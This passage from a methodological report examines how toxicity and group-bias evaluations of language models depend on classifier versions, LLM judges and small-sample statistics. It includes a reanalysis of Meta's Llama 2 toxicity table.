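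Retraining also changed the toxicity ranking in HELM, a public benchmark that had tested 37 language models. HELM scored each model's outputs when the model joined the benchmark and kept the result, so it could score later models with a different version of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was less than six months old, the toxicity rate changed for 13 models and the rank for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first is least toxic, because its rate fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell three places although its rate stayed at 10.1%. Ranks exaggerate the effect, since only about one percentage point separated 23rd place from 34th.

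No single correction can convert old scores into new ones, because retraining a classifier changes its scores more for some texts than for others. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored outputs from several methods for making models less toxic. The expected maximum toxicity of one method, UDDIA, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of the paper's acceptance. Its standing relative to the other methods still worsened, because their scores had fallen too.

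Researchers often introduce a further error by scoring new outputs with the current version of Perspective but sorting the prompts into toxic and non-toxic by their published scores. The current version would score many of the "toxic" prompts as non-toxic, so models look less toxic on them than they would if the researchers had rescored the prompts too.

Tests that use the same version of Perspective can still count toxic outputs differently. Gehman's procedure uses the score for the whole text, while HELM used the score for the first passage Perspective picked out. HELM also counted identical toxic outputs for a prompt only once but divided by all five outputs, so a model that repeated one insult five times had a toxicity rate of 20% on that prompt.

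### One classifier as filter and judge

Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their review by what they did with Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussions, and 29 to filter pretraining data. The other 18 critiqued it. Jigsaw retrained Perspective throughout this period without version numbers or a complete record of changes, so readers usually can't tell which version produced a result.

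They also criticize using the same tool to filter a model's training data and then grade the model. If a classifier misses politely worded prejudice against a group, that text stays in the training data, the model learns to imitate it, and the classifier misses it again in the test. If the classifier wrongly flags harmless text in African American English, the filter removes that text. The model may then become worse at understanding and writing the dialect, which a toxicity test does not measure. In both cases, the model gets a good score partly because the filter and the test share errors.

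Hartmann and colleagues support this argument with evidence from many earlier studies, but they have not measured the size of the effect. Researchers could do so by training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then having people label both models' outputs about each group. ToxiGen has a weaker form of the same problem, because the dataset supplies both the prompts and the classifier's training data. If a kind of hostility is missing from ToxiGen, it is therefore missing from the prompts, and the classifier may also miss it.

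### After Perspective closes

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain in service until 31 December 2026, and the company will not help users move directly to another tool. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a standalone service of this kind.

Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets and benchmarks. Their archive covers 6,162,826 texts, of which Perspective scored 5,897,618 (95.7%). It includes RealToxicityPrompts, Civil Comments and PolygloToxicityPrompts, but neither ToxiGen nor BOLD appears in its list of datasets. For each text, it gives the time of the request, between May and August 2026, and scores for toxicity and five related attributes, such as insult and identity attack. Users have to rely on the request time in place of a version number, which Perspective never provided. The archive does not include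 the texts, so users have to get them from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

The archive makes it possible to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. For RealToxicityPrompts, it also allows a comparison between the scores published in 2020 and those from 2026. But a toxicity test needs scores for text that a model has just written, and nobody will be able to get those from Perspective. What others can still check depends on what a study has published:

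| Published material | What others can still do after the closure |
|---|---|
| Outputs and scores | Recalculate the rates at any threshold, and score the outputs with another classifier |
| Outputs only | Score the outputs with another classifier, but not check the Perspective scores |
| Scores only | Recalculate the rates at any threshold, but not check the scores |
| Rates only | Cite the rates as historical results |

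Researchers can still compare a new model with GPT-2, whose outputs Gehman and colleagues released, by scoring both models' outputs with the same new classifier, but they can't add the new model to an old table of Perspective results. They could try using the archive to predict Perspective's scores from another classifier's scores. However, most of the archived texts are comments and posts by people, so the predictions might be inaccurate for chat answers, and the size of the errors might differ between groups.

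### Replacement classifiers

Researchers can download Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, so a saved copy will give the same scores years later. It was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions and therefore shares much of Perspective's definition of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic regardless of tone or intent, and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

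Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models trained to check whether a text breaks a written policy. A researcher can include a definition of toxicity in the prompt, which makes the definition explicit and easy to adapt. But two teams that give the same guard model different policies are measuring toxicity differently, and Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers record prompt versions no more carefully than model versions. This problem is easier to solve than Perspective's because the model's weights are public, so a team only has to publish its exact prompt.

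OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories. It has the same weakness as Perspective, because OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" or withdraw it. This may not matter for a comparison made within a single day. For results collected over several years, a downloaded classifier with known faults is safer, even if the service is better, because the service's faults may change.

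### Language-model judges

A language-model judge gets an instruction, usually with a definition and a list of permitted labels, followed by the output to assess. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, for example, told its judges to count evasions as refusals. Changing this rule would change the refusal rates even if every response stayed the same.

Language-model judges often agree with people more closely than older classifiers do. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had 15 people rate the toxicity of each of 521 machine-written sentences from 1 to 7. They tested ten language models as judges with three prompts and four rating scales, for a total of 120 combinations. On average, the judges' mean ratings differed from the human mean by 0.16 points. Detoxify's mean rating was 1.03 points below the human mean, and Perspective's was 0.82 points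 below it.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers. Perspective estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic, not how toxic they would find it, so when its scores are stretched to a scale from 1 to 7, not all of the resulting differences are errors. Recalibration could remove at least part of the classifiers' average error.

Changing only the language-model judges' rating scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. Judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average when the scale ran from −3 to 3, probably because they used zero to mean "neutral". Zero on that scale corresponds to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, so a researcher who counts ratings of 4 or higher as toxic would include harmless sentences that judges had rated zero. More detailed prompts with examples reduced the judges' average deviation on toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 points.

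The choice of model made the largest difference. In a separate task, judges marked exam answers as right or wrong and were correct 96.5% of the time on average. However, the share of their errors that came from accepting wrong answers changed by up to 56.1 percentage points when the researchers switched models. Two toxicity judges with the same accuracy could likewise report different toxicity rates if one mostly missed toxic text and the other mostly flagged harmless text.

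#### Agreement by group

These averages don't show whether a judge is equally accurate for every group. Becker and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5 mini label the outputs from the original HateBench study, which already had human labels. Its labels matched the human ones 86.4% of the time. It missed about 8% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 18% of the others, so it would label a substantial share of texts hateful even for a model that wrote nothing hateful in this style.

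The judge's F1 score was 0.754 for texts about Asian people, 0.761 for Black people and 0.771 for non-binary people, compared with 0.959 for Christians and 0.955 for Mormons. F1 also depends on the proportion of a group's texts that are hateful, so these differences don't reflect error rates alone. But they are large enough that this judge's error rates should also be measured separately for each group.

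The judge's accuracy also depended on which model had written the text. In a new sample of 900 outputs, it disagreed with people on 36% of those from OPT, an older pretrained model, but on none from GPT-5 nano. This makes it risky to use a judge to compare pretrained models with chat models.

Sometimes the judge returned none of the permitted labels. People labeled 124 such cases and found 70 (56%) hateful, compared with 31% of all outputs in the new dataset. Leaving these outputs out would therefore make a model look less hateful than it is.

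Researchers also use language models to estimate how members of a group would judge a text. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the group in question. A language model's single estimate of how many women would find a comment toxic was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. Reasoning before answering could make the estimates worse, because models then tended to apply a fixed definition of toxicity instead of predicting the group's opinions.

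This is more encouraging than the earlier attempts to imitate individual raters, but it doesn't mean language models can replace human raters in group comparisons. People still did better on a test of sensitivity to differences between groups, and Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse for small or very specific groups.

#### The judge's own safety training

Preference training teaches a chat model what its developer considers harmful. When the model becomes a judge, it may apply the same standard to other models' outputs. This could explain why two judges put the harmful compliance of Llama 3.1 8B at 0.11% and 1.12% in the 2026 audit. The difference of about one percentage point is six times the largest gap between groups under the first judge, whose rates for the 13 groups ranged from 0.04% to 0.20%. (That isn't true of every model. Airavata's rates ranged from 2.58% to 8.99%.)

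The lower rate came from the Llama judge, which belongs to the same family as the tested model. It might be lenient toward text that resembles its own, or the Qwen judge might be stricter with every model. Comparing the judges' rates for all 22 models would help distinguish these explanations. Both judges were also tested, so each graded its own outputs.

Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) rejected Perspective for *TriEval* because an outside service can change or disappear. They instead used Claude Haiku as the judge, and also included it among the tested models, alongside three open ones. Claude Haiku runs on Anthropic's servers, so the evaluation still depends on an outside company, and the judge may favor its own answers. A panel of judges from different developers, none of them among the tested models, would be better, but the judges could still make the same mistakes.

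A fixed judge can also give different answers for the same text. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotypes, ran GPT-5.4 mini twice on the same 200 responses at temperature zero. Twelve of the stereotype labels (6%) changed, mostly in borderline cases. The judge still agreed with two human annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other.

Checks against human labels are still rare. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2026 analysis in which fewer than 8% of studies that used a language-model judge to evaluate generated text had explicitly validated it against human judgment.

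### What a report has to record

The outputs are the most important thing to publish, together with their prompts and the group that each prompt mentions. Later researchers can then score old and new outputs with the same instrument, even if the original one no longer exists. To make the original rates reproducible too, a report should include:

- the score or label for every output, the date of scoring, and the exact version of the classifier or judge
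- the threshold, whether a score equal to it counts as toxic, and the rates at several other thresholds
- for a judge, the full prompt, the rating scale, the temperature and any reasoning settings
- the treatment of refusals, blank or repeated outputs, and outputs without a valid label
- a sample of human labels for each group and each tested model, with the instructions that the annotators received

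Pozzobon and colleagues found that the RealToxicityPrompts paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, but its code does not.

A benchmark that keeps adding models also needs a fixed set of control texts. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring this set whenever the benchmark adds a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore the outputs of all earlier models or, where they can't, mark the old results as outdated. For group comparisons, the control set should contain enough texts about each group to reveal a scoring change that affects only that group.

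## Small and uneven groups

BOLD has 23,679 prompts, but only 12 are about Hinduism and 29 about atheism. When Meta compared sentiment between groups for *Llama 2*, it left both out because they had so few prompts. If a model wrote nothing toxic in response to the 12 prompts about Hinduism, its measured toxicity rate would be zero, but a model with a true rate of 22% would also produce no toxic outputs on 12 prompts about one time in 20.

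If none of $n$ outputs is toxic, the highest true rate that remains plausible (at 95%, one-sided) is the $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This gives 22% for 12 prompts and 10% for 29. For larger numbers of prompts, $3/n$ gives nearly the same answer, so zero toxic outputs on 600 prompts still allows a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

The usual margin of error is zero when every result is the same, so it can't show the uncertainty in a zero count. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for small tests, such as the Wilson interval, which never has zero width. Resampling the data (the bootstrap) has the same problem, because every sample drawn from identical results is identical too. When Esiobu and colleagues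 bootstrapped results for one version of the chatbot BlenderBot 3, the 95% interval for negative regard toward "a Mormon" ran from 100% to 100%.

Leaving out small groups avoids wide intervals, but Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) warn in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that it can further marginalize people who are already marginalized, since nobody then checks how the model treats them. Reporting a small group's rate with its wide interval at least shows how little is known.

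### Group sizes in the Llama 2 table

If each of $n$ prompts has one output, the standard error of a toxicity rate $R$ is

$$\text{SE}(R) = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

For two groups with separate prompts, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}(R_A - R_B) = \sqrt{\text{SE}(R_A)^2 + \text{SE}(R_B)^2}$$

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. It describes how much the result would vary with a new sample of similar prompts. The margin would be much smaller if it only had to cover how the model continues these exact prompts, but few readers are interested in only those.

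Meta's table of toxicity rates omits the group sizes needed to calculate these intervals, but readers can work them out from the percentages, because each percentage is a whole number of toxic outputs divided by the number of prompts. For Mexicans, 459 prompts would give 151 toxic outputs for Llama 2 70B (32.90%), 143 for the 7B model (31.15%) and 84 for Falcon 7B (18.30%), all matching the table to two decimals. A wrong size would match a given percentage only about 5% of the time. The sizes below were calculated this way and match every percentage for ten pretrained models and all the tuned ones. The intervals use Wilson's method.

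| Group | Prompts | Toxic outputs, Llama 2 70B | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexicans | 459 | 151 | 32.9% | 28.8–37.3% |
| Women | 641 | 199 | 31.0% | 27.6–34.7% |
| Jewish people | 536 | 164 | 30.6% | 26.8–34.6% |
| Latinos | 743 | 226 | 30.4% | 27.2–33.8% |
| Black people | 591 | 168 | 28.4% | 24.9–32.2% |
| Muslims | 548 | 142 | 25.9% | 22.4–29.7% |
| LGBTQ people | 604 | 135 | 22.4% | 19.2–25.8% |
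| People with mental disabilities | 624 | 134 | 21.5% | 18.4–24.9% |
| Middle Eastern people | 431 | 92 | 21.3% | 17.7–25.5% |
| Asians | 883 | 188 | 21.3% | 18.7–24.1% |
| Native Americans | 502 | 101 | 20.1% | 16.8–23.8% |
| Chinese people | 437 | 74 | 16.9% | 13.7–20.7% |
| People with physical disabilities | 591 | 100 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.2% |

The sizes add up to 7,590, but Hosseini and colleagues give 6,541 for the filtered dataset, and neither paper explains the difference of 1,049. Meta may have used another version of the dataset, or some prompts may count toward two groups. If every prompt about Mexicans also counted toward Latinos, and every prompt about Chinese people toward Asians, that would account for 896 of the 1,049. The formula for the gap would then not apply to those two pairs, because the groups in each pair would share prompts.

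For Llama 2 70B, the gap between Mexicans and women is 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.7 to 7.4, so the data don't show which group has the higher rate. The gap between Mexicans and people with physical disabilities is 16.0 points, with an interval from 10.7 to 21.2, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Instruction tuning widened the gap between MPT's highest and lowest group rates by about one point. By the same calculation, however, the gaps before and after tuning each have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

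In the chat models, individual outputs determine the rates. The 0.16% for women in Llama 2-Chat 70B is one toxic output in 641. Its Wilson interval runs from 0.03% to 0.88%, while the interval for Middle Eastern people, with no toxic outputs in 431, runs from 0 to 0.88%. The result doesn't distinguish women from any of the groups with none. (The usual formula would give an interval for women from −0.15% to 0.46%, although a rate can't be negative. Several hundred prompts are not enough for that formula when only one output is toxic.)

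### Two rows with misplaced columns

In the rows for MPT 30B and Falcon 40B, ten of the 13 printed percentages in each row are impossible given the sizes of the groups they appear under. For example, MPT 30B has 32.68% under Native Americans, but with 502 prompts the nearest possible values are 32.67% and 32.87%. With the 459 prompts about Mexicans, 150 toxic outputs would give 32.68%.

Every percentage in both rows fits once the columns are in a different order, which suggests a misprint:

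| Group | MPT 30B, as printed | MPT 30B, reordered | Falcon 40B, as printed | Falcon 40B, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexicans | 31.49 | 32.68 | 29.61 | 29.85 |
| Women | 15.56 | 21.68 | 21.05 | 23.40 |
| Jewish people | 26.82 | 30.60 | 29.85 | 29.10 |
| Latinos | 16.51 | 31.49 | 23.20 | 29.61 |
| Black people | 25.21 | 25.21 | 23.11 | 23.52 |
| Muslims | 19.04 | 26.82 | 25.83 | 25.55 |
| LGBTQ people | 20.32 | 19.04 | 23.52 | 25.83 |
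| People with mental disabilities | 24.36 | 16.51 | 29.10 | 17.31 |
| Middle Eastern people | 30.60 | 24.36 | 23.40 | 23.20 |
| Asians | 15.74 | 15.74 | 19.59 | 19.59 |
| Native Americans | 32.68 | 20.32 | 17.31 | 23.11 |
| Chinese people | 13.87 | 15.56 | 25.55 | 21.05 |
| People with physical disabilities | 21.68 | 13.87 | 13.54 | 13.54 |

Black people and people with physical disabilities each have 591 prompts, so size alone can't distinguish the two groups. The table assigns the higher of the two rates to Black people because their rate is higher in every other pretrained model.

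The reordered rows also look much more like those of the other models. In both, Mexicans, Latinos and Jewish people have the three highest rates, and people with physical disabilities have the lowest. A reader would conclude from the printed row that MPT 30B is most toxic about Native Americans, but its rate for that group is probably about 20%.

### Why repeated outputs are not independent

A researcher with few prompts can easily generate more outputs for each one, but twenty-five outputs from one prompt mostly give a precise estimate for that prompt. They are weak evidence of how the model would continue other text about the group, because one prompt may lead to toxic text nine times out of ten and another almost never.

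Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. With $N$ prompts and $m$ outputs for each, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\text{Var}(R) = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{m}\right)$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the true rates of different prompts, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of outputs for the same prompt. More outputs per prompt reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the prompts' true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one output per prompt, two outputs reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of outputs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

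If a model generates $m$ outputs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between two outputs for the same prompt, treating all outputs as independent makes the variance too small by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. Suppose a group has 20 prompts with 25 outputs each, a toxicity rate of 25% and a correlation of 0.3. Treating the 500 outputs as independent gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The correct figure is 5.5 points, the same as for 61 independent outputs. Researchers can account for the correlation by averaging the outputs for each prompt and calculating the standard error from the 20 averages.

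The regard results of Esiobu and colleagues probably have this problem. The study used only ten prompt templates for each of six groups, yet the 95% interval for GPT2-XL's negative regard toward "the gay person" is 31.4–38.1%. An interval that narrow would normally need about 780 independent outputs. The bootstrap apparently resampled outputs rather than templates, so the interval describes the precision of the estimate for these ten templates only. If outputs from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, an interval that covered similar templates would be almost three times as wide.

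Lowering the temperature, as Meta did, makes repeated outputs nearly identical, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. A prompt that leads to toxic text 30% of the time at the normal temperature may never do so at a very low one, while another may go from 70% to 100%. This can increase the variation between prompts, which generating more outputs per prompt can't reduce, and it may change the overall rate of toxic text.

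Prompts can also be related to each other. BOLD may include several sentences about the same actor, and GPT-3 generated many ToxiGen statements from overlapping lists of examples. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within such sets. These were three times as large as ordinary standard errors on a reading test with several questions per passage, and 1.9 times as large on a set of maths problems translated into several languages. The intervals for Llama 2 above don't account for any such clusters, so they may be too narrow.

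Errors of this kind are common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluation results, the same model's scores on two test runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

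When prompts differ only in the group's name, the researcher can calculate the difference between groups A and B for each template, then the standard error of those differences. A template that provokes toxic text about every group then adds little noise to the gap. If the results for A and B have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 across templates, pairing halves the variance of the gap. (Miller's example gives a reduction of one-third, but its figures work out to one-half.) ToxiGen and BOLD don't allow pairing because they use different sentences for each group.

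### Why the largest gap is overstated

Suppose 13 groups all have a true toxicity rate of 25% and 584 prompts each, the average size in Meta's test. Each measured rate has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the highest will exceed the lowest by about 6 points on average by chance alone. The observed difference of 16 points for Llama 2 70B is far larger, but a difference of 5 or 6 points would be weak evidence that the model treats the groups differently.

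Lum and colleagues show that this problem affects all the common summaries of differences between groups, including the highest rate minus the lowest and the average distance from the mean. Random errors move the rates apart more often than they bring them together, so the summaries are too high on average, and small groups make this worse. If a researcher divides the same data into 40 languages and then into 15 age groups, the model will seem more biased by language than by age even when the true differences are equally large. The bias measure in *Attention Pruning*, which adds up each group's distance from the average, has the same fault and would come to about 18 points for the 13 identical groups above.

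Bootstrapping doesn't fix this, because resampling adds more random error to the error already in the sample. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true rates and measured the variance between groups. None of the 1,000 bootstrap intervals for this variance contained the true value of zero.

They recommend subtracting the variance that chance would produce. For $K$ groups with an average rate of $\bar{R}$, the corrected variance is

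$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_g (R_g - \bar{R})^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_g \text{SE}(R_g)^2$$

For bootstrap intervals, they subtract a larger amount to account for the second round of error. With this change, between 93% and 99.7% of the intervals in their four simulations contained the true value.

The correction lowers the standard deviation between groups only from 5.6 to 5.3 points for Llama 2 70B. It has a much larger effect for Falcon-instruct 7B, lowering the standard deviation from 1.4 points to 0.9, because chance accounts for about 60% of the variance between that model's groups. If all 13 groups had the same true rate for Falcon-instruct, differences at least as large as those observed would still occur about 6.5% of the time. The model's rates in the table range from 6.02% for Muslims to 11.19% for Jewish people, which is weak evidence that it writes differently about any of the groups.

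Researchers can also check gaps, including the largest one, by shuffling the group labels. They reassign the labels to the prompts at random, record the largest gap, and repeat this thousands of times. The results show what gaps to expect if the group makes no difference. If a prompt has several outputs, they must all get the same label. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar control, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

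### Rankings and multiple comparisons

Thirteen groups form 78 pairs. If all the groups had the same true rate, about four pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Two groups of average size with rates near 25% must then differ by about 8.7 points to count as significant, compared with 5.0 points for a single pair chosen in advance.

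With this correction, the rate for Mexicans in Llama 2 70B is clearly higher than the rates for seven of the other groups, but not clearly higher than those for women, Jewish people, Latinos, Black people or Muslims. Mexicans or any of these five groups could have the highest true rate, so the data don't support naming a "top three". The similar order in other models doesn't establish which group's rate is highest, because all the models received the same prompts.

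The correction matters even more for chat models. ChatGPT's highest rate, 0.66% for LGBTQ people, comes from four of its 15 toxic outputs. If those 15 had been spread at random across the prompts, LGBTQ people would have received four or more about 3% of the time, but at least one of the 13 groups would have done so about a third of the time. A researcher who picks the group with the highest rate after seeing the results, and tests only that group, will get too many false positives.

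In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, Llama 3.1 8B complied harmfully with 0.20% of hostile prompts about women (about 19 outputs) and 0.04% of those about Muslims (about four). For one pair of groups chosen in advance, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time, but the probability of finding one among all 78 pairs could be as high as 20%. A joint test of all 13 groups is more sensitive, and it gives p < 0.01 even if the groups whose rates the paper doesn't mention were exactly average (assuming equal group sizes and independent prompts). The rates therefore probably do differ between some groups under this judge, although it is less certain which ones.

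### Combining and dividing groups

Combining groups gives more precise rates but can hide differences between them. Llama 2 70B has a toxicity rate of 19.3% on the 1,215 prompts about mental or physical disability, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, compared with about 3 points for each group separately. But the rate is 21.5% for mental disability and 16.9% for physical disability, and the combined rate depends on how many prompts the dataset has about each.

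Meta's overall rates avoid this dependence on group size. The 24.60% for Llama 2 70B is the plain average of the 13 group rates, so the 883 prompts about Asians count no more in total than the 431 about Middle Eastern people. Counting every prompt equally would give 24.69%. The difference is tiny here but could be large in a dataset with less even groups.

A compromise is to keep the groups separate but move each rate toward the average, moving less certain rates further. Statisticians call this partial pooling or shrinkage. With the corrected variances above, the rate for Mexicans in Llama 2 70B would fall from 32.9% to about 31.7%. In Falcon-instruct, the rate for Jewish people would fall from 11.2% to about 8.9%, because most of the variation between that model's groups looks like chance. Shrinkage makes extreme rates more realistic on average, but it can understate the rate for a small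 group that really is treated worse.

Dividing groups further makes the estimates less precise. If the 7,590 ToxiGen prompts were also split evenly across two genders and three age ranges, each of the 78 combinations would have about 97 prompts, and a rate of 25% would have a margin of almost 9 points. Real datasets are much less even. Of the almost 200,000 prompts in Esiobu and colleagues' AdvPromptSet, 53,660 mention women, but only 15 mention a sexual orientation other than the usual categories. In one test, GPT2-XL with an instruction to avoid bias had its highest toxicity rate on those 15 prompts. The 95% interval ran from 0% to 46.7%, so the result provides almost no information about the group.

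Esiobu and colleagues report only combinations with at least 20 hostile and 20 benign prompts. This excludes, for example, prompts that mention both Black and heterosexual people, because writers rarely mention heterosexuality, which readers tend to assume. They describe a significant increase in toxicity on hostile prompts labeled both "transgender" and "homosexual", compared with any other combination of gender and sexuality. The rate was 63.6%, from only 44 prompts. The next highest was 54.8%, from 42 prompts labeled "male" and "heterosexual", and the gap of 8.9 points has an interval from about −12 to 30. The rate for "transgender" and "homosexual" does not differ significantly from any of the other three at the 5% level, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. The two labels may also refer to different people in the same sentence, so the prompts are not necessarily about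 gay transgender people.

Small groups also distort the bias score that Esiobu and colleagues use, which counts a group against the model unless the upper end of the group's interval is below the overall rate. With few prompts, the upper end is high almost regardless of what the model writes. Adding prompts without changing the model could therefore lower the score.

### How many prompts would be enough

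A researcher can choose the sample size before running the test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ at the 5% level, the number of independent prompts needed for each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

This is Miller's formula for comparing models, adapted to two groups with separate prompts. The last column accounts for all 78 pairwise comparisons among 13 groups.

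| True rates | Prompts per group, one comparison | Prompts per group, 78 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 670 |
| 25% and 30% | 1,250 | 2,880 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 2,630 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 5,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 54,000 |

Meta's test used an average of 584 prompts per group, enough to detect a gap of about 7 points between groups when a pretrained model's rates were near 25%. It was far too small to compare groups for Meta's chat models. If one group's true rate were 0.1%, another's would have to be roughly 1.6% for the test to reliably detect the difference. Even the full ToxiGen dataset, with about 21,000 statements per group, is smaller than the 23,500 per group needed to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%.

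Generating several outputs per prompt helps, but only up to a point. If outputs for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, evaluators would still need about 7,000 prompts per group, however many outputs they generated. The classifier would also have to be extremely accurate, because a difference of 0.1 percentage points between the groups' false alarm rates would be as large as the gap being measured, and more data would not remove it.

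More provocative prompts can reduce the number needed. If they raised the two rates to 2% and 4%, about 1,140 prompts per group would be enough. But the test would then measure how the model responds to provocation, and the gap in ordinary use could be smaller, larger or reversed.
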